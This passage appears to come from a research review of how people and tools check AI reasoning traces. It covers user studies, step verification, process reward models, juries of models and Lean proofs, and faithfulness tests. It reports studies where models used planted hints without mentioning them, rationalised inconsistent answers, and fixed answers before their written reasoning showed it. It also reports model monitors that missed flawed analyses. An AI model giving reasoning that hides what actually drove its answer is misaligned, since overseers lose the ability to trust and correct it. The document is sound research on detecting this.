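Participants judged reasoning more accurately when it was shown as plain steps than as a plan, although the plan was their favourite format, with 26% of the votes. With plain steps, they located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct traces. With the plan, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. The series of smaller problems got the most votes for helping people evaluate reasoning critically. Participants located 90.5% of the errors with it, but they also raised false alarms most often, on 20.8% of correct traces.

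Each participant checked each format only once, so the differences in false alarms rest on only a few judgements. The large gap in locating errors is the stronger finding. The traces also averaged only about four steps, and every final answer was correct. The advantage of plain steps may not hold for a raw trace of several thousand words.

A third experiment, reported in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gave 68 people factual questions with an answer and either sound or flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning reduced the share of answers participants accepted from 94% to 86%, and their trust in the information from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5.

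This is some evidence that readers respond to the content of the reasoning, but it does not show that they made better decisions. In the paper's example, the system correctly says that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning first places the city in California. A reader who rejects the answer because of that slip has noticed a real error but reached the wrong conclusion. Reasoning can contain errors even when the answer is correct, so a user who learns to judge one may still misjudge the other.

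### Why displayed reasoning persuades

One proposed mechanism is ease of reading. Psychologists have found that people who read a fluent explanation feel they understand more than they do. Fernandes and colleagues tested a version of this idea by checking whether participants' ratings of trust and appeal predicted how much they overestimated their own scores. Both ratings were higher when participants saw reasoning, but only appeal predicted overestimation when the two were analysed together. This result fits the fluency explanation but does not establish it, because the appeal scale measured interest and excitement, not ease of reading. Participants also filled in the scale after the task, so those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed the task more.

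In Palod and colleagues' study, participants said that the one-sided argument, which was clearer than the raw trace, helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written that argument after seeing only the question and R1's answer, with no information about how R1 got there. Participants accepted more answers when they found a raw trace helpful than when they found it unhelpful (87% compared with 36%), but they judged fewer correctly (56% compared with 67%).

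The presence of reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. There is only weak evidence that readers also take length as a sign of effort. Chen and colleagues cut their long version down to the first of its three lines of argument, and the two versions produced nearly the same agreement. Fernandes and colleagues' participants showed almost identical trust whether they saw summaries or full traces. Sun and colleagues varied whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request, and found no significant effect.

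Agreement with the verdict is a stronger candidate. Among Park and colleagues' participants, agreement with the AI's moral judgement was closely correlated with trust in the AI (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and people who agreed more caught fewer errors. People may read less critically when the conclusion seems right to them. But the researchers asked about errors before agreement, so finding an error may instead have lowered agreement, and they do not claim to have shown which came first. The doctor could also read less critically, because a doctor who respects the senior colleague may already lean towards C.

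The last mechanism is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring can explain why people follow AI advice in general, but not all of the effect of showing reasoning. Chen and colleagues' participants committed to their own decision before they saw anything from the AI, and seeing its reasoning still moved them towards the AI's recommendation.

As a remedy, Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking users to set out their own reasoning before seeing the model's. About 21% of their participants with full traces and 29% of those with summaries described doing something similar unprompted, working out an answer and then comparing it with the model's. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that choosing an answer first is not enough. Writing down reasons for it might work better, because people could then compare their reasons with the model's, but neither experiment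 tested this.

The tone of the reasoning also has an effect, though the experiments disagree on what it changes. Park and colleagues reworded the same reasoning with confident phrases such as "without doubt" or hedges such as "perhaps". Across reasoning with and without errors, readers reported errors in 40.5% of confident versions and 50.4% of hedged ones, but their trust hardly changed. Sun and colleagues added a sentence stating that the system was certain or uncertain. Participants accepted 96% of answers with the certain version and 84% with the uncertain one, and their trust was also higher with the certain version. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues' participants could compare both versions, while Park and colleagues' participants each saw only one. In both studies, the experimenters added the confident wording, so it gave no information about whether the reasoning was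 sound.

### What may help users judge better

An explanation can move people's beliefs towards or away from the truth, depending on its content. In research at the MIT Media Lab, deceptive AI explanations moved people further towards misinformation than a true-or-false label alone did. Correct reasoning can help people judge answers, especially when they have little other information. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who said they could not solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 59% for those who saw the raw trace and 57% for those who saw a summary. Sun and colleagues' participants described using the steps to see where bad information had come in, or whether the system had considered what they were thinking of.

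A better layout can make a long trace easier to follow. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had a second model divide R1's traces into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution, and write a short summary of each. Readers could click from a phase to the original text. In two of the three traces tested, R1 spent most of its steps on checking and refining (65% and 88%), which suggests how much of this material a reader of the raw text has to get through. With either of two interactive layouts, the 18 participants understood the model's strategy better than with plain text and found that the task took less effort.

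Readers can understand a strategy without knowing whether it worked. Someone could follow every phase of the trace about the four drugs and still miss a mistake about drug B. Felder and colleagues' layouts also rely on a second model to label and summarise the phases, but unlike the commercial summaries, they keep the original text one or two clicks away, so a suspicious reader can check the labels and summaries against it.

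Opposing arguments are the most promising approach in these experiments, although the evidence is limited. Users shown Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often and tied with those shown the raw trace for the most correct judgements. These arguments are also easy to produce, since a model can write them without access to the original reasoning. A short argument against C might prompt the doctor to ask about drug B, whereas a polished argument for C would not.

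However, the doctor cannot learn from such a case why the system chose C. A model asked to argue against a correct answer will also have to produce some argument. Among participants who said they knew the answer to a problem, those who saw arguments on both sides judged the AI correctly 62% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw only its answer. These subgroups were small and self-selected, so the gap may not be real, but it is a reason to test the method on experts before giving it to them.

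### From volunteers to the doctor

Expertise is the most important difference between these participants and the doctor. Chen and colleagues suggest that specialists may trust their own knowledge more, or may find reasoning in their field's jargon especially convincing. Participants also earned cents for a correct judgement and answered in a single session. A doctor has far more to lose from a mistake, less time for each question, and months to learn where a system tends to fail. Chen and colleagues deliberately gave no feedback between rounds, so their results cannot show whether people would learn to discount the reasoning.

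The planted errors also differ from the problem in the doctor's trace. Park and colleagues removed steps that the argument needed, so a careful reader could in principle notice the gap. The pharmacological argument in the doctor's trace works without the colleague's note, so the study's detection rates cannot show how often readers would notice that the note is missing.

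## Checking whether the reasoning steps are valid

Checking whether a trace's steps are valid doesn't require access to the model, but unaided readers often miss errors, as the experiments with planted flaws showed. Researchers have therefore tried using expert reviewers, trained models, web searches and formal proof.

### Truth and inference

To check a step, a reader identifies its claim, the premises it rests on and the rule that is supposed to link them. The reader then asks whether the claim is true and, separately, whether it follows from the premises. Suppose the doctor asks whether a daily dose of 5 mg per kilogram keeps a 62 kg patient below a limit of 400 mg, and the trace has three steps.

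| Step | Premises | Rule | Is the claim true? | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The daily dose is 5 × 62 mg | The question | Dose = rate × weight | Yes | Yes |
| 2. That makes 320 mg | Step 1 | Multiplication | No, it makes 310 mg | No |
| 3. The dose is below 400 mg | Step 2 | 320 is less than 400 | Yes | Yes, but from a false premise |

The answer, yes, is correct even though the second step is wrong. For a patient weighing 79 kg, the same 10 mg error would change the total from 395 mg to 405 mg and make the answer wrong.

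A step can also have the opposite fault from step 3. In "The kidneys clear drug B, and this patient's kidneys are failing, so C is the safest of the four," every claim may be true, but the first two give no reason to prefer C to A or D.

Graders disagree about cases like step 3. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong and gives no credit for a step without adequate justification. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) records only the first false step and does not treat a missing justification as an error. The same trace can pass one standard and fail the other, so error rates from different studies are hard to compare.

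### Expert reviewers

Expert review is slow. Pandit and colleagues' annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps of competition mathematics, or about 16 minutes per step, including repeated review.

Experts also disagree about where an argument goes wrong. In a pilot for Yeadon and colleagues' study, six annotators read 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Any two of them agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

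Checking the steps is difficult partly because, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, a mistaken step can look plausible given what came before and cause a visible contradiction only later. A reader who works forwards and stops at the first suspicious line will then blame the wrong step. The paper's method also checks whether each step can support the next, and uses any mismatch to search backwards for the original error.

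The main study by Yeadon and colleagues covered 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 contained an error. Most of these errors mattered little because the model corrected them or abandoned that line of thought, they concerned side remarks, or the answer was the same either way. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions. One question was whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "falls", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is the wrong quantity.

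Earlier models gave correct answers with flawed reasoning far more often, at least in olympiad mathematics. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis in which only 12.5% of o1's correct final answers had fully correct reasoning, and none of DeepSeek R1's did. The subjects and grading standards differ too much to say how much models have improved.

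### Models that score each step

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people created the training data by marking about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral.

To avoid that expense, developers often estimate the scores automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step:

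score of a step = continuations that reach the reference answer ÷ continuations sampled

This measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. In the dosing trace, nearly every continuation from "320 mg" would correctly conclude that the dose is below 400 mg, so the false step would score close to 1.

Researchers test such models on benchmarks where the task is to find the first wrong step. The best known is ProcessBench, which uses four sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiads. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the first mistake in flawed solutions and its accuracy at recognizing solutions that have none. A model that approves every solution gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its score is 0.

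Good results on ProcessBench did not carry over to harder material. One leading process reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 when Pandit and colleagues gave it the same task on recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, a general model prompted to find errors, scored highest of the 29 systems they tested, at 69.7. The weaker systems scored poorly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

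General models still lead on most of these tests. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports ProcessBench scores between 80 and 85 for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 was the best of them at judging whether whole solutions from Hard2Verify were sound, with a balanced accuracy of 86% (the average of the success rates on sound and flawed solutions, so guessing gives 50%). Pandit and colleagues had measured 90% for GPT-5 a year earlier with a different prompt, so there is no clear sign of progress on this test.

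The prompt can greatly affect how well a model checks a proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that a stricter step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27% because the model began to reject sound proofs. The paper also describes how models accept flawed proofs, either by repeating the flawed reasoning and agreeing with it or by supplying a missing argument and crediting it to the proof. One of the paper's prompts makes use of the second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repairs were substantial.

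Giving a checker the correct answer helps less than it seems to. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, and providing the reference answer raised the models' average balanced accuracy from 64% to 80%. But the models got better at catching errors only in solutions with wrong answers, where comparing the two answers is enough to reveal a problem. A rule that compared the answers and ignored the reasoning would have scored 89%.

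The researchers then told the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. Fable 5 flagged 19% of these solutions, down from 83% when it saw no reference answer. This matters in practice because reference answers can be wrong. Of 99 benchmark questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a faulty reference answer.

### A jury that passed bad security analyses

Li and colleagues tested models as checkers of computer security analyses, which can sound expert even when they are wrong. Three open-weight models examined pieces of code and reported whether each piece contained a vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) then judged the analyses. Each saw the code, the raw trace, the final answer and the reference answer. The researchers took a majority vote on each of the three points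 and converted the votes into a single label of correct, partially correct or incorrect.

They compared these labels with a human reviewer's on 59 tasks not used to develop the jury's instructions, excluding analyses the reviewer could not settle. The baseline is the score from labelling every analysis "correct", the most common human label.

| Model that wrote the analyses | Analyses | Jury's accuracy | Baseline | Incorrect analyses that the jury labelled incorrect |
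|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 59 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 4 of 16 |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0 of 8 |

The jury did worse than the baseline for all three models and identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. It labelled 27 of the other 30 partially correct and 3 correct. Its "incorrect" label was also unreliable, since the human reviewer had judged 18 of the 25 analyses that received it to be correct.

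One accepted analysis concerned a C program that joins two copies of a text. C marks the end of a text with a null character. The program measures the text with the function strlen, reserves room for two copies plus a final null, and fills the space using strcpy and strcat. According to the model's analysis, an attacker could cause an exploitable overflow by putting a null character in the middle of the text, because strlen would stop there and return too short a length, and the copies would then overrun the reserved space.

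The first part is true. If the text is "abc", a null and then "def", strlen returns 3 and the program reserves 7 bytes. But strcpy and strcat stop at the same null, so they write "abcabc" and a final null, which is exactly 7 bytes. The argument is valid only if these functions copy past the null, and nothing in the trace shows that they do. All three jurors accepted the analysis, but both human experts rejected it.

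The task was hard for people too, but they did better than the jury. A second expert who received the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the first (kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15.

These figures don't estimate how often model juries fail in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues oversampled cases that the monitor had got wrong. One person supplied the main labels, and the second expert reviewed only DeepSeek-14B's analyses. The jury also looked better on the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, scoring 0.66 against 0.53 for DeepSeek-14B, although that difference could be chance. A jury from three different companies reached 0.71, but one member returned usable votes on only 15 of the 59 analyses. Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem, because jurors who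 had to quote code as evidence for each condition labelled almost nothing as correct.

### Outside sources and tools for long traces

Some steps depend on facts that a reader has to look up, such as whether the kidneys clear drug B.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users what they found hard about diagnosing errors in traces. The users complained that traces were long and repetitive, and that backtracking and self-correction made it hard to connect a conclusion to its premises. They had to search the web themselves to check facts. Some started their diagnosis with the model's plan, others with its key assumptions or with passages where it kept repeating itself.

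The researchers built a tool called ReasonDiag for such users. It splits a trace into sentences, picks out those with a checkable claim, and has a model identify the premises of each. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence on the claims. To check each inference, a model translates the premises and conclusion into logical formulas, and a solver called Z3 tests them. The user sees a map of the trace with suspect steps in red, lines from each step to the steps that depend on it, and the evidence behind each warning.

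On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found an average of 80% of the errors, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a standard error-finding prompt. Only 31% of its warnings were right, compared with 43% for GPT-5. The low share is partly by design, because the tool flags claims when it finds no sources or conflicting ones, and flags inferences that rely on an unstated assumption. Wrongly flagging an early step also makes everything that depends on it look suspect, and such chains accounted for 44% of the false alarms.

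Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, though no comparison group worked from plain text. One participant traced a wrong baseball statistic back to a sentence in which the model had written "but I'm not sure". The model then repeated the figure as fact in later steps. Others found that the tool showed them where a problem was but not why the step was wrong. Working that out took them longer for faulty logic than for false facts.

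### Formal proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. The writer states a theorem and gives a series of commands, called tactics, that reduce it to simpler goals until none remain. A core program, the kernel, checks the resulting proof against fixed logical rules. It accepts a proof that 5 × 62 = 310 and rejects any attempted proof that 5 × 62 = 320.

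Readers can trust a proof that passes the check without trusting the trace that led to it, because the kernel checks only the formal proof against the formal statement. Even if the model reasoned badly, copied the proof or found it by luck, anyone who reruns the check will get the same result. But a process reward model's score is only as reliable as the reward model.

Readers still have to trust the kernel and know that the formal statement means the same as the original question, since a correct proof of a different theorem doesn't help them. In *Magenta* (2026), a second model checks the translation separately by comparing the statement with the question and the proposed answer. It must approve a faithful translation even if the answer is wrong, because the proof stage is meant to catch that error. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) translates the Lean version of a student's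 proof back into ordinary language so that the student can see how the system interpreted each step.

Formal checking works less well on the trace itself. A single written step often combines several operations, as *FaithSieve* (2026) notes, so someone has to split it up before Lean can check it. The translation into Lean may also correct a bad argument without flagging it, in which case Lean accepts reasoning that the trace doesn't contain. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), models wrote a Lean proof after each trace. Few of the proofs passed, and those that did typically consisted of a single automated command that bore little resemblance to the reasoning in the trace.

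Rejection by Lean is also weaker evidence than acceptance, because a sound step can fail over a technicality. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had models write proofs with a Lean command for each sentence, then labeled each sentence by whether Lean accepted its command. Another model reviewed a sample of the failures that looked technical and judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound, depending on the type of failure. The researchers discarded proofs with such failures, but even in the two largest categories of apparently mathematical errors, the reviewing model judged 13 of 30 steps sound.

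The labels were still useful. A small model trained on them, which reads only ordinary language, labelled every step correctly in 75% of new proofs. The same model trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* did so in 60%. The test proofs came from the same process as the first version's training data, which gave it an advantage, but it also did better on three of four outside benchmarks.

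For the doctor, Lean could check the dose arithmetic and whether the choice of C follows from the stated facts about the four drugs, but not whether those facts are true.

### What a valid argument leaves open

A valid argument from true facts supports the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on that argument or on the colleague's note. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite an experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan in which models learned to write explanations that conveyed a checker's verdict, such as whether Lean accepted a proof. These explanations could be accurate about the verdict without reflecting how the model had reached its answer.

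The model may also have relied on a faulty step. For example, it could have compared the false total of 320 mg with the limit.

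## Testing whether the steps produced the answer

To find out whether the model used its false total of 320 mg, a researcher can change the total in the trace to 420 mg and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes from yes to no, the model relied on the total. If the answer stays the same, the model either ignored the total or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Most tests of faithfulness are interventions like this one, and each detects only some of the ways a trace can misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

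### Adding a cue

The best-known test gives the model an outside reason to choose an answer and checks whether the trace mentions it. To run it with the colleague's note, a researcher collects 200 drug questions on which the model normally picks something other than C, then adds a note to each saying that a senior colleague favours C. Suppose the model switches to C on 50 questions, and 15 of those 50 traces mention the note:

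acknowledgement rate = traces that mention the note ÷ answers that switched to C = 15 ÷ 50 = 30%

The other 150 questions don't count, because the note did not change the answer.

Some of the 50 answers might have switched anyway, by chance or because small changes in wording can change an answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that such noise changed about 1% to 5% of answers, compared with 10% to 30% when they added a cue. To correct for it, the researcher reruns the 200 questions without the note and counts how many answers move to C. If 5 do, the note probably caused only 45 of the 50 switches, and the rate becomes 15 ÷ 45, or 33%. This assumes that no trace behind a chance switch mentions the note. The correction is larger when the cue is weak. If only 10 answers had switched and 3 traces had mentioned the note, the same 5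 chance switches would raise the rate from 30% to 60%.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, a cue that nobody would give as a reason for an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the traces contained arguments for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

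Those models predate reasoning models. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%, averaged across the types of hint. One type stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used this type, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning traces that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving the hints out to save space.

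Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of traces. In one example, the trace switched abruptly from the correct answer to the hinted one without giving a reason. A careful reader could notice such a switch without knowing about the hint. The researchers caution that their multiple-choice questions were too easy to require reasoning in the trace, and that a model might be less able to leave out its real reasons on a harder task.

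Acknowledgement rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a trace mentions a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that different classifiers disagree systematically because they measure different things. It also reports, from a rough keyword count, that models mentioned hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers. A user who sees only the answer would therefore miss some of the influences the trace discloses.

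### Asking the model afterwards

A doctor who suspects that the note mattered could ask the system. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned a hint in 20.7% of trials. When a follow-up question asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them, they said they had noticed one in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that models notice hints and choose not to report them.

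The 20.7% covers every trial, while Anthropic's figures cover only trials in which the hint changed the answer, so they are not comparable. All of Mehta's hints pointed to wrong options. In one trial, a tag marked the wrong definition of GDP as verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored it and answered correctly. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, even though the hint did not influence the answer.

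The 99.4% is weak evidence too, since the follow-up question invites a yes. When Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, they reported finding some in 68% of trials. Also, in 382 trials a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and Mehta classifies 317 of these as cases where the model denied it at the follow-up. Perhaps the models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them, which is what the doctor needs to know.

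Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. They then mentioned hints in 21.8% of trials.

### What an unmentioned cue proves

If the doctor's trace leaves out the note, the pharmacology in it may still have produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Their method, causal mediation analysis, pairs prompts with traces from different runs. With invented numbers for the doctor's question, it works like this:

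| Prompt | Trace | Probability of answering C |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 10% |
| With the note | Written without the note | 25% |
| Without the note | Written with the note, but not mentioning it | 40% |

The second row differs from the first only in the prompt, so the note's direct effect is 15 points. The third row differs from the first only in the trace, so the effect through the trace is 30 points. In this case the note led the model to C mainly by changing what the model wrote about the drugs.

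In three small models, Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint giving a professor's opinion had a statistically significant effect through the trace on every set of questions. This effect was sometimes larger than the hint's direct effect and sometimes smaller. When metadata in the prompt gave away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, as one would expect if the trace were mostly a justification.

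The researchers argue that many traces labelled unfaithful are only incomplete. As further evidence, they sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several traces would mention the hint. For one model given the professor's opinion, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. However, the result would be about the same if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and the doctor reads only one trace.

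The mediation result is more persuasive. It shows that a researcher cannot conclude that the reasoning played no part in producing the answer just because it omits the hint. But even if the trace is only incomplete, the doctor cannot tell from it that the note biased the comparison.

### Changing the trace

The other kind of test changes the reasoning and keeps the prompt the same. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four such tests of a large Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

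In the first test, researchers cut the trace short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If that answer already matched the one given after the full trace, the remaining sentences probably did not produce it. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any reasoning, the model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the trace less for science. Need does not explain every result, however, because on a set of logic questions the trace changed answers fairly often but barely improved accuracy.

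The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning trace. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population with at least four. It correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%, which was option D. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose C, 4.67%, so the trace clearly influenced its answer.

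The last two changes tested whether something other than the meaning of the words was helping the model. A second model paraphrased part of the trace, which would have disrupted any information hidden in the choice of words, but performance stayed about the same. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave the model the same number of extra tokens to compute with but no content, and the model did no better than when it answered immediately. Neither result holds for all models. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained with filler tokens learned to benefit from them.

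Editing tests can understate or overstate how much a model relied on a step. A model asked for the square root of 144 may both remember the answer and calculate it. If a researcher deletes the calculation, the model may still answer from memory, and the calculation will look irrelevant even if the model was using it. Barez and colleagues also point out that an edited trace may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves unpredictably. The answer may then change for reasons unrelated to the deleted step.

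### Correct steps that did nothing

A step can be valid or invalid, and it may or may not have produced the answer, so there are four possible combinations. The television problem illustrates two of them, and Barez and colleagues give examples of the other two. In the first example, the stated steps were valid but did not produce the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, then described the method taught in school, carrying the one. Researchers who traced its activations found that it had combined calculation with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. In the second, an invalid step did not produce the answer. A model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm wrongly gives the third side as 16 cm, then uses the correct length, 13 cm, without comment.

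| | The step produced the answer | The step did not produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid step** | "24% of 30% is 7.2%", leading to D. Changing the step changed the answer. | "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the one", when the model had reached 95 by another route. |
| **Invalid step** | The planted "20% of 30% is 6%", leading to the wrong option, C. | "The third side is 16 cm", followed by a correct perimeter of 30 cm. |

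Checking the steps, as in the previous section, shows which row a trace belongs in (whether its steps are correct) but not which column (whether they produced the answer). An outsider can spot the bottom-right case most easily, because a third side of 16 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm cannot both be right. The top-right case has no such contradiction, and it is where readers are most likely to trust a trace without good reason.

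### Reversing the question

Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. A model that follows one consistent rule must answer yes to one and no to the other.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, and its reasoning cited India's location in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have used the same fact to answer yes. It answered no again, and this time its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time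 and to the second 63% of the time.

The test covered 4,834 such pairs and 15 leading models. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions, the model leaned towards yes or no across similar questions, and the answer it leaned towards was wrong for the less accurate version. GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13% of pairs, R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04%, or two pairs.

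These rates are far below the share of hints that models leave unmentioned, but the two tests measure different things. Reversing a question can detect only reasoning that is distorted to keep the answer the same when it should change. If the doctor asked whether C is safer than B and then whether B is safer than C, a model following the colleague's note would answer yes and then no, and so pass the reversal test.

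A failure could also have a cause other than rationalisation. The wording of a question could affect which facts the model recalls, and the model could then genuinely reason from those facts to the wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider rationalisation more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

### Reading the answer before the trace reaches it

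Researchers with access to a model's activations can check how early the final answer is already present. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with R1 and gpt-oss-120b, using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's final answer from its activations. They applied the probe at successive points in each trace. They then compared its predictions with the results of interrupting the model to demand an answer, and of using a second model to identify which answer, if any, the text had reached so far.

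On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could accurately predict the final answer from the start of the trace. The second model, which read only the text, could not do so until much later, because R1's text still read as if the answer were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the trace went on, which suggests that R1 was working out the answer as it wrote.

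To measure this, the researchers compared how quickly the probe and the text reader gained accuracy over the trace. A difference near zero means that the text keeps pace with the activations. For R1, the difference was 0.42 on the easier questions and 0.01 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss, at 0.44 and 0.23, so the text can still lag behind the activations on harder questions. Stopping generation once the probe was confident could cut 80% of the tokens on the easier set and 30% on the harder set, with similar accuracy.

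Signs of hesitation often reflected real uncertainty. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. If the doctor's raw trace leans towards B and then returns to C, that is some evidence that the model was undecided, although the researchers could not consistently match individual reversals to individual shifts.

Suppose a probe detects C in the activations before the doctor's model has compared any drugs. The comparison then probably did not produce the answer, but the probe does not show what did. The model could have taken C from the note or remembered the right drug from a textbook. To find out which, the researcher would have to delete the note and run the probe again. The trace could still be true, because reasoning that comes after the conclusion can be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues note. For example,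 it would be faithful if the model remembered C as the standard choice and wrote that it did.

### Testing the tests

Researchers can check a faithfulness test only on traces whose faithfulness they already know. One way to get such traces is to give a model a known reason for its answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) altered what models took to be true. One version of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

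A working test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random scoring would do half the time. The researchers tried seven tests, including versions of Lanham and colleagues' four, on two models and four tasks. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Tests that measured how much the answer's probability changed did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed.

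Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used human judgements instead. Their labels came from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), for which experts annotated more than 1,000 traces from four models. The main score they examined removes one step at a time:

score = average change in the probability of the model's answer when one step is missing

A high score should mean that the answer depends on the steps. The researchers measured how well each method separated faithful from unfaithful traces, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

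| Method | All traces |
|---|---|
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.35 |
| Knowing only whether the answer was wrong | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the question and the trace | 0.78 |

Step removal did worse than chance because it tended to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can rederive the missing step, so its answer hardly changes. A model that is justifying a fixed answer may depend more on the exact text of its trace. The result also appeared on a separate set of traces that the researchers had labelled by adding hints. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar reversal, in which removing the trace had less effect on the more faithful of two models.

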